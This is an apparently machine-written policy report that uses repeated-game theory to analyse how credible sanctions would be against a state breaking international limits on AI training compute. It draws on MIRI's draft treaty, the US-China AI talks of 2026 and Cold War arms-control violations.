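# Credibility of sanctions against a state that breaks AI limits

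## What sanctions are meant to do in an agreement on AI limits

AI limits are restrictions that states agree to place on their own development of advanced AI, such as a pause or a cap on the computation used to train a model. Sanctions are penalties that other states impose on a member that breaks the limits. No such agreement is in force. Ideas about how to enforce one come from draft treaties and game theory, and many are borrowed from arms control.

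A group of states might ban every training run above $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs when it trains a model, and inspectors might then find one member breaching the ban with a job five times that size in a data centre it never declared. The cap comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want governments to halt work on AI that far exceeds human ability. The forbidden job would not be large by the standards of AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released in 2025, took about as much computation as this job.

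The other members could demand the chips, stop trading with the state, sabotage the data centre or bomb it. They could also go back to training large models of their own, or accept an apology. Every option except accepting an apology has immediate drawbacks for them, and the training run continues while they argue.

In this report, "compute" means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems. The state that broke the cap is the defector, and a state that penalizes it is a punisher. Writers on economic sanctions call them the target and the sender. A "sanction" is any penalty that punishers impose for a breach, from extra inspections to an air strike. "Economic sanctions" are those limited to trade and finance.

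Detecting a breach and responding to it are separate tasks. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) distinguish verification, which gives states information about whether others comply, from enforcement, which changes what a defector stands to gain. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) Even with good verification, a state could expel the inspectors and train AI in the open, and the others would know about the breach but still have no response to it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the methods in their own draft for finding secret violations do nothing to prevent open ones.

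### The basic game

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model of why a state would break limits that it had reasons to accept. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Here, two states each choose between complying with the limits and advancing beyond them. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is for each state.

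| | State B complies | State B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **State A complies** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **State A advances** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B complies, A gets 4 by advancing and 3 by complying. If B advances, A gets 1 by advancing and 0 by complying. Advancing is better for A in both cases. The same is true for B, so both advance and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying.

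Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these same payoffs at one stage of their argument, and warn that only the order of the numbers matters. They cut the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because they argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for everyone, including the winner. They then cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 because they doubt that being first would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate all other states. The second cut removes the dilemma. A state that expects the others to comply now gains nothing by racing, and even a slight penalty would make compliance the better choice.

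They may well be right about the true payoffs. But a government acts on the payoffs it believes in, and sanctions have to deter a government that believes the payoff is 4, so the table above is the right one to use.

Suppose first that the states play only once and that some outside authority fines anyone who advances. A fine larger than 1 is enough. It brings the lone advancer below 3, and it brings a state in a mutual race below 0, so complying becomes the better choice in both columns. The fine has to be larger if the authority might miss the breach. Say that it catches a defector with probability $q$, stops the forbidden run, and takes a further penalty $F$. The defector gets $3 - F$ if caught and 4 if not, and breaking the limits pays unless

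$$F \geq \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

To deter a breach, the penalty $F$ must be at least 0.25 times the gain from an undetected breach if the chance of detection is 80 per cent, and 4 times that gain if the chance is 20 per cent. If the other states only stop the run and restore the earlier situation, $F = 0$ and a breach is worth trying unless detection is certain, because the defector risks nothing. A sanction meant to deter must therefore leave the defector worse off than if it had complied.

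States have no outside authority to collect the fine, so they have to deter a defector through their own later moves. In a repeated game, the same states face the same choice each round, and each can base its next move on what the others did in this one. The discount factor, written $\delta$, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts today. A state with $\delta = 0.9$ values a benefit in the next round at nine tenths of the same benefit now. A government that fears losing office, or doubts that the agreement will last, has a lower $\delta$.

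Take the simplest threat, which game theorists call a grim trigger: both states comply until one of them advances, and after that both advance for ever. A state that always complies can look forward to

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}.$$

A state that breaks the limits gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, which comes to

$$4 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Complying is at least as good as breaching whenever $\delta \geq 1/3$. With these numbers, even a rather impatient state complies without any treaty organisation or fine, because it wants to avoid what follows a breach.

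Two features of AI make the result less comforting. One is the length of a round, which is the time the others need to notice a breach and respond. A government might value a benefit a year away at half of what it is worth today. If the others take a year to respond, $\delta$ is 0.5 and the government complies. If they take two years, $\delta$ falls to 0.25 and it breaks the limits, even though the threatened punishment is the same.

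The other is that a breach may end the game. Breakout is an advance beyond the limits that succeeds before others can answer it. Suppose that a breach leads to breakout with probability $b$, after which the defector gets 4 in every round and has nothing further to fear, while with probability $1-b$ the punishment follows as before. The condition for compliance becomes

$$\delta(1-b) \geq \frac{1}{3}.$$

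At $b = 1/3$, the state has to value the next round at least half as much as the present one. Once $b$ passes two thirds, the threat of later punishment cannot sustain the agreement by itself, however patient the state is. The punishers would then need a way to stop the run while it is still in progress.

The threat also has a flaw. Punishment lowers the punisher's payoff from 3 to 1, along with the defector's, so after a breach both have a reason to renegotiate and return to compliance as if nothing had happened. A defector that expects this is not deterred. It is therefore important that the threat be credible, meaning that the punisher would still want to carry it out after a breach.

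### What a defector would face under MIRI's draft

Proposals for AI limits tend to cover thresholds and inspections in much more detail than punishment. MIRI's draft is unusual in having two articles on what happens after a breach, with notes on the precedent for each.

Suspected violations are ordinarily handled under Article XI. A member that suspects another raises its concern, and the accused state replies within days. If the reply does not settle the matter, an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, takes it up. If the Council finds a violation, it can take any of four measures: require additional monitoring or restrictions on the state's AI activities, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that members take what the draft calls Protective Actions.

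The first two measures need the defector's cooperation. Elsewhere, the draft lets the treaty's technical body slow the connections between chips, so that they can run existing models but not train new ones, or have hardware switched off where inspectors cannot be sure of its use. All of this requires inspectors on site. Giving up hardware is a heavier penalty and reduces what the state could do in a second attempt, but the state will hand over its chips only if it wants to remain a member. The draft gives it some reason to stay, because members may buy AI chips and run them under supervision but may not sell them to states outside the treaty.

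The third measure puts the burden on the states that impose the sanctions, because the Council can call for sanctions but has no trade of its own to cut off. Scher and colleagues took this measure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose council can recommend collective measures and bring a grave case to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council. Neither article specifies how large the economic sanctions should be, how long they should last or which members should bear the loss.

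As a last resort, Article XII allows a member to take Protective Actions when there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else, inside or outside the treaty, is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement or is about to start. These actions must be "necessary and proportionate" to prevent it, and they include cyber operations against the project, the seizure of chip clusters, and military strikes on hardware. Except in emergencies, members should first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

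The article also limits this permission. A member that acts must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. It may not use the occasion to seize territory, change a regime or extract resources, and it must stop once the forbidden activity has verifiably ceased or the chips are gone. The other members agree not to treat a measured action as a provocation or retaliate against it. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can apply the measures of Article XI to a member that abused its right.

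Under these articles, Protective Actions stop when the danger stops. This is a sensible restraint on war, but it means the actions are designed to end a forbidden run and impose no penalty beyond the damage they do. In the formula above, $F$ is the value of the destroyed hardware plus the losses from any earlier economic sanctions. If the hardware is worth little compared with what a defector hopes to gain, or if a strike is unlikely, the deterrent is weak.

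The promise not to retaliate also binds the defector if it is still a member. But that state has already broken the training cap, so it may be willing to break this promise too.

If the United States or China is accused, one of the Council's two original members would be judging its own case. Article XII gets around this by letting a single member act on its own evidence and face review later, but this means the treaty's gravest measures need the least agreement beforehand.

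Arms-control treaties usually leave the threat of force unspoken. Scher and colleagues state it openly because deterrence is central to their scheme and, they argue, works better when everyone knows the incentives in advance. Stating the threat does help against a defector that would otherwise misjudge the other members, but it doesn't make those members willing to act. The operative verbs in both articles are "can" and "may", so no member has to do anything to a defector. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to use limited force. If they are right, the threat is credible, but mostly because of what those leaders believe, not because of the wording of Article XII. Leaders who are less afraid of superintelligence will give more weight to the lost trade and the risk of war, and a defector will try to guess which kind of leader it is dealing with.

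Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour cooperation over racing, make a similar complaint about the field. They see a "paucity of concrete proposals" for enforcement that would be likely to influence major powers, and name severe economic sanctions as the baseline known from other contexts. They say enforcement would need to be very strong and perhaps respond to rather small deviations. Those two requirements are hard to meet together, because states that suffer heavily from every sanction they impose will be tempted to overlook a training run slightly above the cap. A state that learns this can exceed the cap a little at a time.

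### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China, which would lead MIRI's coalition, have begun to talk about AI, but their talks are at a much earlier stage than the arrangement MIRI proposes. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry announced the dialogue after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. At a summit in Washington in September, the two sides named the dialogue and agreed to hold the next session by November. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House described it as a forum on the "risks and benefits" of super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Both governments also confirmed that they had agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI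 safety channel* reported.

The agreement contains no penalty, and it is hard to see what one would punish, since a state that has not accepted a limit cannot break it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as carrying no commitment to slow development. The incident channel allows each government to warn the other about a serious accident with its own models, but neither side has said publicly what would count as a serious accident or what should follow an alert. A government that was secretly training past a cap would have no reason to use the channel.

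Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said that he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it. Trump mentioned no penalty for crossing the guardrails, and the two countries cannot set one until they define what the guardrails are.

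The most definite commitment to come out of Shenzhen concerns weapons. Bessent said on November 20 that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This restricts how armed forces use AI but not the training of more capable models, and Bessent named no consequence for breaking it. In the same interview he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead over China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs among the unresolved issues.

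## Why both sides may agree to call off a punishment

Suppose State A has broken the limits and both states are now carrying out the grim trigger. At a discount factor of 0.9, the rest of the game is worth 10 to each state if the punishment goes on, and 30 if they drop it and go back to complying.

Subgame perfection, the usual test of a threat in game theory, does not detect this problem because it checks only whether any one player would abandon the punishment alone. Here neither would, because a state that complies while the other advances gets 0 instead of 1. But governments talk to each other, so the two states can agree to abandon the punishment together. For this reason, Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubted that players would carry out a punishment that hurts them both, or that the prospect of it would deter anyone. They also saw the threat as inconsistent,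 because players who believe that cooperation can last have no reason to give it up for ever after one of them cheats once.

State A can foresee this before it breaks the limits. If it expects B to forgive it at once, a breach brings 4 in the first round and 3 in every later round, which beats steady compliance at any discount factor. So the agreement, which looked safe for any $\delta$ of at least 1/3, is not safe at any $\delta$.

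### Weak renegotiation-proofness

An agreement with sanctions needs a plan for every contingency, including a breach and a defector that refuses its punishment. From each situation onward, following the plan has a certain value for each state. Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect plan weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to two situations of which one is strictly better for both players than the other. Write $v_A(x)$ for what State A can expect from situation $x$ onward. The plan fails if it contains any two situations $x$ and $y$ with

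$$v_A(x) > v_A(y) \quad \text{and} \quad v_B(x) > v_B(y).$$

The grim trigger fails this test because it contains one situation worth 30 to each state and another worth 10 to each. A plan under which both states always advance passes because it contains only one situation. So a bad agreement can pass, since passing only means that the states will never have a joint reason to switch from one part of the plan to another.

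For patient players, Farrell and Maskin reduce the definition to two conditions that are easier to check. For each possible defector, there must be a way to play a round as punishment that meets both. The defector must get less than it would under the agreement, even if it cheats on the punishment in the way that suits it best, and the punisher must get at least as much as it would under the agreement. Mutual racing meets the first condition, because the defector can get at most 1 and the agreement offers 3, but it fails the second, because the punisher also gets 1.

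The injured state needs to do at least as well during the punishment as it did while the agreement worked. Otherwise it has a reason to stop the punishment, and the defector always has one. Some games have no suitable punishment. In Farrell and Maskin's variant of stone-paper-scissors, the player being punished can always secure at least as much as the player punishing it. If the players can renegotiate, they can do no better in the repeated version of that game than in a single play.

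### One round of penance

The prisoner's dilemma has a suitable punishment. After A breaches the limits, A complies for one round while B advances, and then both comply again. If A keeps advancing instead, both get a payoff of 1 in that round and the punishment starts again in the next.

| | Breach | Penance | Every later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State A (defector)** | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| **State B (punisher)** | 0 | 4 | 3 |

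When A proposes calling off the punishment, it is asking B to accept a payoff of 3 instead of 4, and B can refuse. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, using punishments from which the punisher always profits. In the usual proofs that repetition supports cooperation, by contrast, the punisher acts only because the original defector would otherwise punish it for being lenient, as noted in the mathematical review of the paper's published version (1989).

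Penance has to do two things to the defector, and both take one line to check. It has to make the breach unprofitable in the first place. Payoffs are the same from the third round on, so only two rounds matter:

$$3 + 3\delta \geq 4 + 0 \cdot \delta, \quad \text{which means} \quad \delta \geq \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

It also has to be something that A would go through with. If A submits, it gets 0 now and 3 in the next round. If it refuses once and submits later, it gets 1 now and 0 in the next round. Submitting is at least as good when

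$$0 + 3\delta \geq 1 + 0 \cdot \delta, \quad \text{which again means} \quad \delta \geq \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The grim trigger needed the same discount factor, so in this game the states lose nothing by giving up threats that they would later cancel. Farrell and Maskin credit van Damme with the result and warn that it is not typical. It depends on an unusual feature of the prisoner's dilemma, which is that one player can hold the other to its minimum payoff while doing very well itself.

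One round of penance is enough here because a breach gains only 1. If advancing alone were worth 5, one round would deter only a state with $\delta$ of at least 2/3. Two rounds would lower the requirement to about 0.58, but three would raise it again to about 0.69, because the defector submits to $T$ rounds only if $3\delta^T \geq 1$. An impatient government would rather take 1 now than wait through a long penance for 3 at the end, so a treaty can't make up for a large temptation just by lengthening the penance.

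Shorter punishments also reduce what an agreement can require of its members, as does poorer monitoring. Harstad (2024) shows this in *On International Cooperation*, a survey of climate agreements, by working out what states will comply with when punishment lasts a fixed number of rounds and a breach may go unnoticed. In the two-state game, if inspectors catch a breach with probability $q$ and an unnoticed breach carries no penalty, the condition for deterrence becomes $\delta q \geq 1/3$.

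Penance is credible only if State B would itself like to exceed the limits, because the 4 it gets from punishing is the value it places on a round of unrestricted training. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that racing alone is worth less than governments think, and if they persuade State B of that, they also remove its reason to punish. A government that values the round at 2, because it fears what the training might produce, will prefer to forgive and get 3.

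### More than two states

Adding a third state changes the payoffs considerably. Suppose there are $n$ states, and each state's compliance gives every state, itself included, a benefit $b$ but lowers the complying state's own payoff by $c$, where $b < c < nb$. (Here $b$ is a benefit, not the probability of breakout.) Each state then does better by advancing, whatever the others do, but each gets more if all comply ($nb - c$) than if all advance (0). The two-state table is the case $b = 3$ and $c = 4$, with 1 added to every payoff.

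If one state breaks the limits and all the others punish it, the defector is the only state complying in the penance round. The others each get $b$ from its compliance and bear no cost. Had they forgiven it, each would have got $nb - c$. They prefer to punish only if $b \geq nb - c$, or

$$n \leq 1 + \frac{c}{b}.$$

With $b = 3$ and $c = 4$, the limit is 2.33, so the penance that worked between two states fails once a third with the same payoffs joins. It fails because three complying states get 5 each, while the two punishers would get only 3. With $b = 1$ and $c = 4$, the limit is 5.

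Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997, published as an article in 1999) derived this limit for treaties in general. At one extreme, $b = 1$ and $c = 149$ allow 150 members, but each gains only 1 from the treaty, so having it hardly matters. This is unavoidable because the inequality requires that the entire agreement be worth no more to a member than one other state's compliance. Barrett concluded that a self-enforcing treaty can hold many states only when there is little to gain from it. According to Mohr's *Three Essays on International Environmental Agreements* (2014), a 1994 paper by Barrett had reached much the same result by characterizing the payoffs that survive renegotiation.

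This is a problem for climate treaties, which Barrett had in mind and which need most of the world to take part. It may be less of a problem for AI limits if only a few states can train the most capable models. Still, even five is a small number for an agreement that also has to cover the states that make chips or could host data centres.

The limit comes from having everybody punish, which suspends nearly all of the cooperation that the punishers value. Fujita and Takashima (2016), in *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements*, go through a way around it that Froyn and Hovi proposed in 2008. Only $k$ of the other states punish, and the rest keep complying along with the defector. A punisher then gets $(n-k)b$ in the penance round, which beats $nb - c$ if $kb \leq c$. The defector gained $c - b$ by its breach, and one round later it loses $kb$,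 because $k$ states have stopped providing the benefit. The breach doesn't pay if $\delta k b \geq c - b$. The same inequality gets the defector to submit, since a refusal saves it $c - b$ now and brings $k$ punishers back in the next round. Together,

$$\frac{c-b}{\delta b} \leq k \leq \frac{c}{b}.$$

The number of members has dropped out. With $b = 1$ and $c = 4$, there can be at most four punishers and there must be at least $3/\delta$, so four will do for any state with $\delta \geq 3/4$, whether the agreement has six members or sixty. (Three would deter only a state that cared about the next round exactly as much as this one.)

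For ten states with these numbers, the round after a breach looks like this:

| | Defector | Each punisher | Each bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All ten comply (forgiveness)** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Nine punish** | −3 | 1 | none |
| **Four punish** | 2 | 6 | 2 |

If nine states punish the violator, each loses 5 units. If only four do, they break even, but the five bystanders lose 4 units each and would much rather forgive.

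Barrett considered smaller groups of punishers in an appendix but rejected them, because every state except the defector had to prefer the punishment and the bystanders never did. Letting the non-defecting states compensate one another did not help, because they would still do better on average by forgiving. Froyn and Hovi set a weaker condition, under which the punishment stands as long as forgiveness would not leave every state better off. The four punishers can therefore uphold it by refusing to forgive.

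The disagreement is about procedure, and treaty drafters can settle it. If lifting the punishment requires unanimity, the four punishers can keep it going. If it requires a majority, the defector and the five bystanders, six of the ten states, will vote to end it. Even under unanimity, the bystanders could cheaply buy off punishers that only break even. Farrell and Maskin were unconvinced that their definition suits games with more than two players, since a smaller group might make its own deal.

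Asheim and colleagues proposed a related scheme in 2006, with two regional agreements and only the defector's own region punishing it. In their example, each region can hold five states, so ten take part instead of the five that a single agreement would hold. Mohr notes that the other region suffers twice, first from the breach and then from the punishment.

States can also keep every member in the agreement by setting milder limits, because the punishment for a breach is then milder too and the punishers can bear it. Barrett suggested this in 2002 and called it a consensus treaty. By Fujita and Takashima's formula, each member's payoff is then at most $b^2(n-1)/c$. For ten states with $b = 1$ and $c = 4$, that is 2.25, compared with 6 under full compliance. Each state would observe 37.5 per cent of the full restriction. After a breach, the nine others would relax to 25 per cent for a round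 while the defector complied in full.

These results all assume that costs rise linearly. Asheim and Holtsmark (2009), in *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation*, let each state choose how far to cut its emissions, with costs that climb faster the deeper it cuts. Full participation and efficient cuts are still possible, but only if states are extremely patient. According to Mohr, 200 countries need a discount factor of at least 0.99, and at 0.95 the agreement achieves less than a fifth of the efficient cuts. Delays in detecting a breach make this requirement even harder to meet, because they lower the effective discount factor. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a breach in the first five-year period would not have come to light until at least two or three years after the period ended.

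During a round of penance, the world also gets more of what the agreement restricts. Two climate papers avoid this by reallocating emissions allowances. In *Cooperation on Climate-Change Mitigation* (Mason, Polasky and Tarui, 2016), the defector emits a low fixed amount while the others expand just enough to keep the total at its efficient level. The punishers can therefore emit more without causing extra warming. *How to cooperate in the emissions game* (Heitzig and colleagues, 2011) shifts obligations in proportion to each state's past shortfall, and proves that under certain conditions no group of players could persuade the rest to abandon the scheme. An AI agreement could copy this if it rationed a total, such as chip-hours per year. This would be harder with a ceiling on the size of a single training run, because one run above the ceiling may be the whole danger, and restraint by other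 states would not offset it.

### Sanctions that cost the punisher

Most of what governments call sanctions differs from penance. Suppose that after the breach both states return to compliance, and B imposes a one-round trade embargo that reduces A's payoff by 2 and B's by 0.5. In theory, this deters any state with $\delta \geq 1/2$, because the state gains 1 from the breach and loses $2\delta$ from the embargo. But during the embargo A gets 1 and B gets 2.5, and both would do better if B lifted it, since each would then get 3.

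The embargo therefore fails the test, and it would still fail if it reduced B's payoff by only 0.05. Making it harsher on A does not help, because the problem is B's loss. CERF (2025), a finance research centre at Cambridge, likewise says that renegotiation "has no bite" in a prisoner's dilemma, where efficient punishments are available, but can matter a great deal in games where cooperation depends on wasteful punishments.

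One remedy is to make the defector, A, pay B an amount $p$ to end the embargo. If B holds out for one round of embargo and A pays in the next, B loses 0.5 and then gains $\delta p$, so B prefers holding out to forgiving whenever $\delta p \geq 0.5$. The two will probably agree on a payment sooner, perhaps before the embargo starts. This is also renegotiation, but it doesn't weaken deterrence if the payment is large enough. A gained 1 from the breach, so a payment one round later deters it only if $\delta p \geq 1$.

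At a discount factor of $\delta = 0.9$, a payment of 0.56 covers the cost to B of its embargo, but deterrence requires 1.11. A punisher that only wants to recover its costs will therefore settle for too little, and the next defector will notice. Payments can also weaken deterrence when they replace penance. Skipping the penance round saves A 3 and costs B only 1, so if the two can trade in the same units, any payment from A to B between 1 and 3 leaves both better off. A payment of 2 preserves deterrence, but with a payment of 1.05, a state with $\delta = 0.9$ gains slightly from its breach.

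In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, Baliga and Evans (2000) study players who can pay each other. They construct a plan in which a cheater pays fines and the other player holds the cheater to its minimum payoff. Mohr reports that this plan passes a stricter version of Farrell and Maskin's test. Compensation can therefore work in principle, but it is unclear whether a nuclear-armed state would pay a fine to its main rival.

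A punisher can gain from a punishment without receiving a payment. It might keep seized chips, protect its own firms from a competitor, weaken a rival it already wanted to weaken, or earn a reputation that deters the next state. Any of these gains could outweigh its losses from an embargo, but the government that decides must see them as real, and they must last as long as the punishment does.

The test for every sanction is therefore whether, after the breach, a state able to block forgiveness gains more from continuing the punishment than from forgiving. The harm the breach did to the punisher doesn't affect this comparison, because it is the same either way. A state may be able to block forgiveness through a veto in a treaty body, or simply because it controls what is being withheld. For example, a state that runs an export ban can keep it in place without anyone's permission.

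MIRI's draft treaty does little to make continued punishment credible, because Article XII's limits on Protective Actions remove most of what a punishing state could gain by continuing. The state would still have an interest in ending the forbidden project, which can make its threat to stop a training run credible, but not a threat of any further penalty.

### Objections to the test

Lifting a sanction takes time and trust, but the theory assumes that the parties can renegotiate without difficulty. Mohr describes a 1997 paper by McCutcheon, which found that American antitrust law can support cartels by making it risky for firms to discuss fixing prices. Firms that avoid frequent meetings cannot renegotiate, so they carry out the price wars that deter cheating on the cartel. States that break off relations after a breach may likewise be unable to negotiate an end to the punishment.

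The size of the effect depends on how much the punishment wastes. An embargo that lowers B's payoff by 0.5 will survive if the talks needed to lift it would lower B's payoff by more. Under the grim trigger with a discount factor of 0.9, each state loses 20, and hardly any negotiation would cause a loss that large. Difficult negotiations therefore protect short, mild sanctions much better than long, ruinous ones. The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026 for AI incidents could weaken deterrence by making talks after a breach easier.

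Game theorists also disagree about the definition. Baliga and Evans consider the weak version much too weak, because in the prisoner's dilemma it allows every outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone, including some very poor ones. States that had agreed on one of these poor outcomes could still all prefer to switch to a better plan. Farrell and Maskin's stronger version addresses this by requiring that no situation in the plan be worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof plan. For patient players, penance between two states also meets this requirement, because no way of playing a round is better for both than one in which the punisher gets 4 and the defector 0. Other games may have no plan that meets it.

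Others think the weak version is too strict. Farrell and Maskin describe a proposal by Pearce that allows punishments that hurt everyone, as long as no rival plan does better in its own worst situation. This is reasonable because a punisher that forgives today may be showing that it will forgive every time, in which case it can't get back to the 3 per round it hoped for. On Pearce's definition, the loss from renegotiation vanishes as players become very patient.

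In Asheim (1989), the original agreement keeps some authority even after a breach, so either player can insist on returning to it. This makes forgiveness dangerous for B, because if B agrees to drop the punishment and starts complying, A can cheat again and then demand a return to the agreed rules, under which nobody is punished for the lapse. Having just seen A break its word, B might well prefer to continue the punishment.

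Which view fits AI limits depends on how much a treaty's text still influences states after a great power has broken it. Two rival states would have little reason beyond their own interests to follow the text. A cautious drafter would probably assume that it has no influence and look for punishments that the punisher wants to continue anyway.

Some legal scholars doubt that treaties need sanctions. Barrett quotes Chayes and Chayes, who observed that treaties seldom authorize sanctions and states seldom use them, and who attributed compliance to a norm of keeping agreements. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that compliance is high because states avoid demanding agreements. Barrett tested the effect of such a norm by assuming that every state keeps any treaty it signs. States could still refuse to sign, and when one did, the rest had to decide whether to go ahead without it. In the model above,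 this led to the same ceiling of $1 + c/b$ on full cooperation.

Finally, people sometimes punish others out of anger or a sense of fairness, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Mohr modelled states that care about equity and the group's total welfare as well as their own payoff. Cooperation then survived at lower discount factors, because punishment hurt a defector more on balance. Such feelings could make a government keep up an embargo that it would be better off dropping. Harstad leaves altruism and reciprocity out of the analysis, arguing that they matter a great deal in daily life but are harder to observe in international policymaking.

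The laboratory evidence that Harstad mentions suggests that resentment may not lead states to punish a breach. In experiments by Vespa and by Battaglini and colleagues, subjects playing complex games that changed over time often based their moves on the current position and ignored how they had reached it. Players who do this do not punish a past breach, whether or not punishing would benefit them. Governments, unlike these individual subjects, have files, allies and voters to remind them of a breach. But a state thinking of breaking the limits would still have some grounds for hoping that the others will respond only to the current situation and leave the breach unpunished.

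## Establishing a breach in time to answer it

A government that would rather forgive a breach can also say that nobody has proved it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in "After Detection, What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). Governments were then discussing a nuclear test ban, and most of the debate was about how to detect secret tests. Iklé pointed out that even near-certain detection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

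A violator has some reason to expect an open society to explain the violation away. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Republican critic of arms control, reworked Iklé's reasons in an article preserved in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983). Politicians who have staked their reputations on a treaty look foolish if it fails. They may also doubt that their evidence would convince voters unless the violator confesses. A leader who announces a violation has to propose a response that will cost more and frighten people more than continuing the talks. Each ally also treats the others' silence as a reason to stay silent. Wallop repeats Iklé's example of the British politician Stanley Baldwin admitting that fear of losing an election had kept him from acknowledging Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles.

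Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and to fail without military measures behind them. "Restorative" military measures return the injured state to the position it held before the treaty. They deter poorly because, as with a penalty of $F = 0$, the violator risks little by trying. If the injured state goes further and takes punitive measures, it gives up on negotiated restraint, pays for a larger military and accepts the risk of a faster arms race, which Iklé called a "double sacrifice".

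His argument also suggests why the injured state might carry out a threat that would hurt it too, instead of renegotiating. A violation should change what that state believes about the violator. Once it concludes that the violator is hostile, it wants the extra weapons for its own protection and is less willing to forgive. But it must first accept that a violation took place and was deliberate, so a violator that can keep either point in doubt may escape the penalty.

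### How much evidence is enough

People speak of "detecting" a violation as if the answer were yes or no, but evidence usually comes in degrees. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, shows how a government should weigh it. Let $r$ be the probability of a breach that the government assumed beforehand, and let $L$ be how many times likelier the evidence is if the other state cheated than if it complied. The new probability of a breach, $P$, follows from

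$$\frac{P}{1-P} = L \cdot \frac{r}{1-r}.$$

The government must also compare its possible mistakes. Say that accusing a guilty state is better than staying silent by an amount $g$, and that accusing an innocent state is worse than staying silent by $h$. If both are positive, it should accuse when

$$P > \frac{h}{g+h}.$$

Suppose that $r$ is 20 per cent and the evidence is ten times more likely if the state cheated than if it complied. Then $P$ is 71 per cent. If $g$ and $h$ are equal, the government needs $P$ to be above 50 per cent, so it makes the accusation. If an accusation would start a trade war that cuts $g$ to a quarter of $h$, the threshold rises to 80 per cent and the government stays silent. Its officials can sincerely say that the case is unproven, although the evidence is the same and only the consequences of acting on it have changed. If $g$ is zero or less, as it is for a punisher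 that would lose more from an embargo than it could gain, no evidence is enough to justify an accusation.

O'Neill's more surprising result is that better inspections can leave a government less sure, after an alarm, that cheating has occurred. Suppose that new inspections double $L$ to 20, but also make cheating so risky that $r$ falls to 5 per cent. An alarm then brings $P$ to only 51 per cent. The new system is still better because it deters more cheating, but when an alarm comes, a reluctant official can reasonably doubt that anyone would risk cheating under such good inspections.

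### Two disputed violations

American officials made much the same assumption about the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building a nationwide missile defence. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outward, since a large radar inland could help guide interceptors. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) reports that officials thought an illegal radar very unlikely because they were nearly certain to detect one. The Soviet Union built one anyway, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. A generation later, Russia developed a missile, the 9M729, that the United States said broke the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

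| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| **Work begins** | 1981 or 1982 | Probably by the mid-2000s |
| **US notices** | July 1983 | By 2008 |
| **US raises it with the other side** | Late 1983 | 2013 |
| **US accuses publicly** | January 1984 | July 2014 |
| **Other side admits a breach** | October 1989 | No admission |
| **Outcome** | Dismantling begins, May 1990 | US leaves the treaty, August 2019 |

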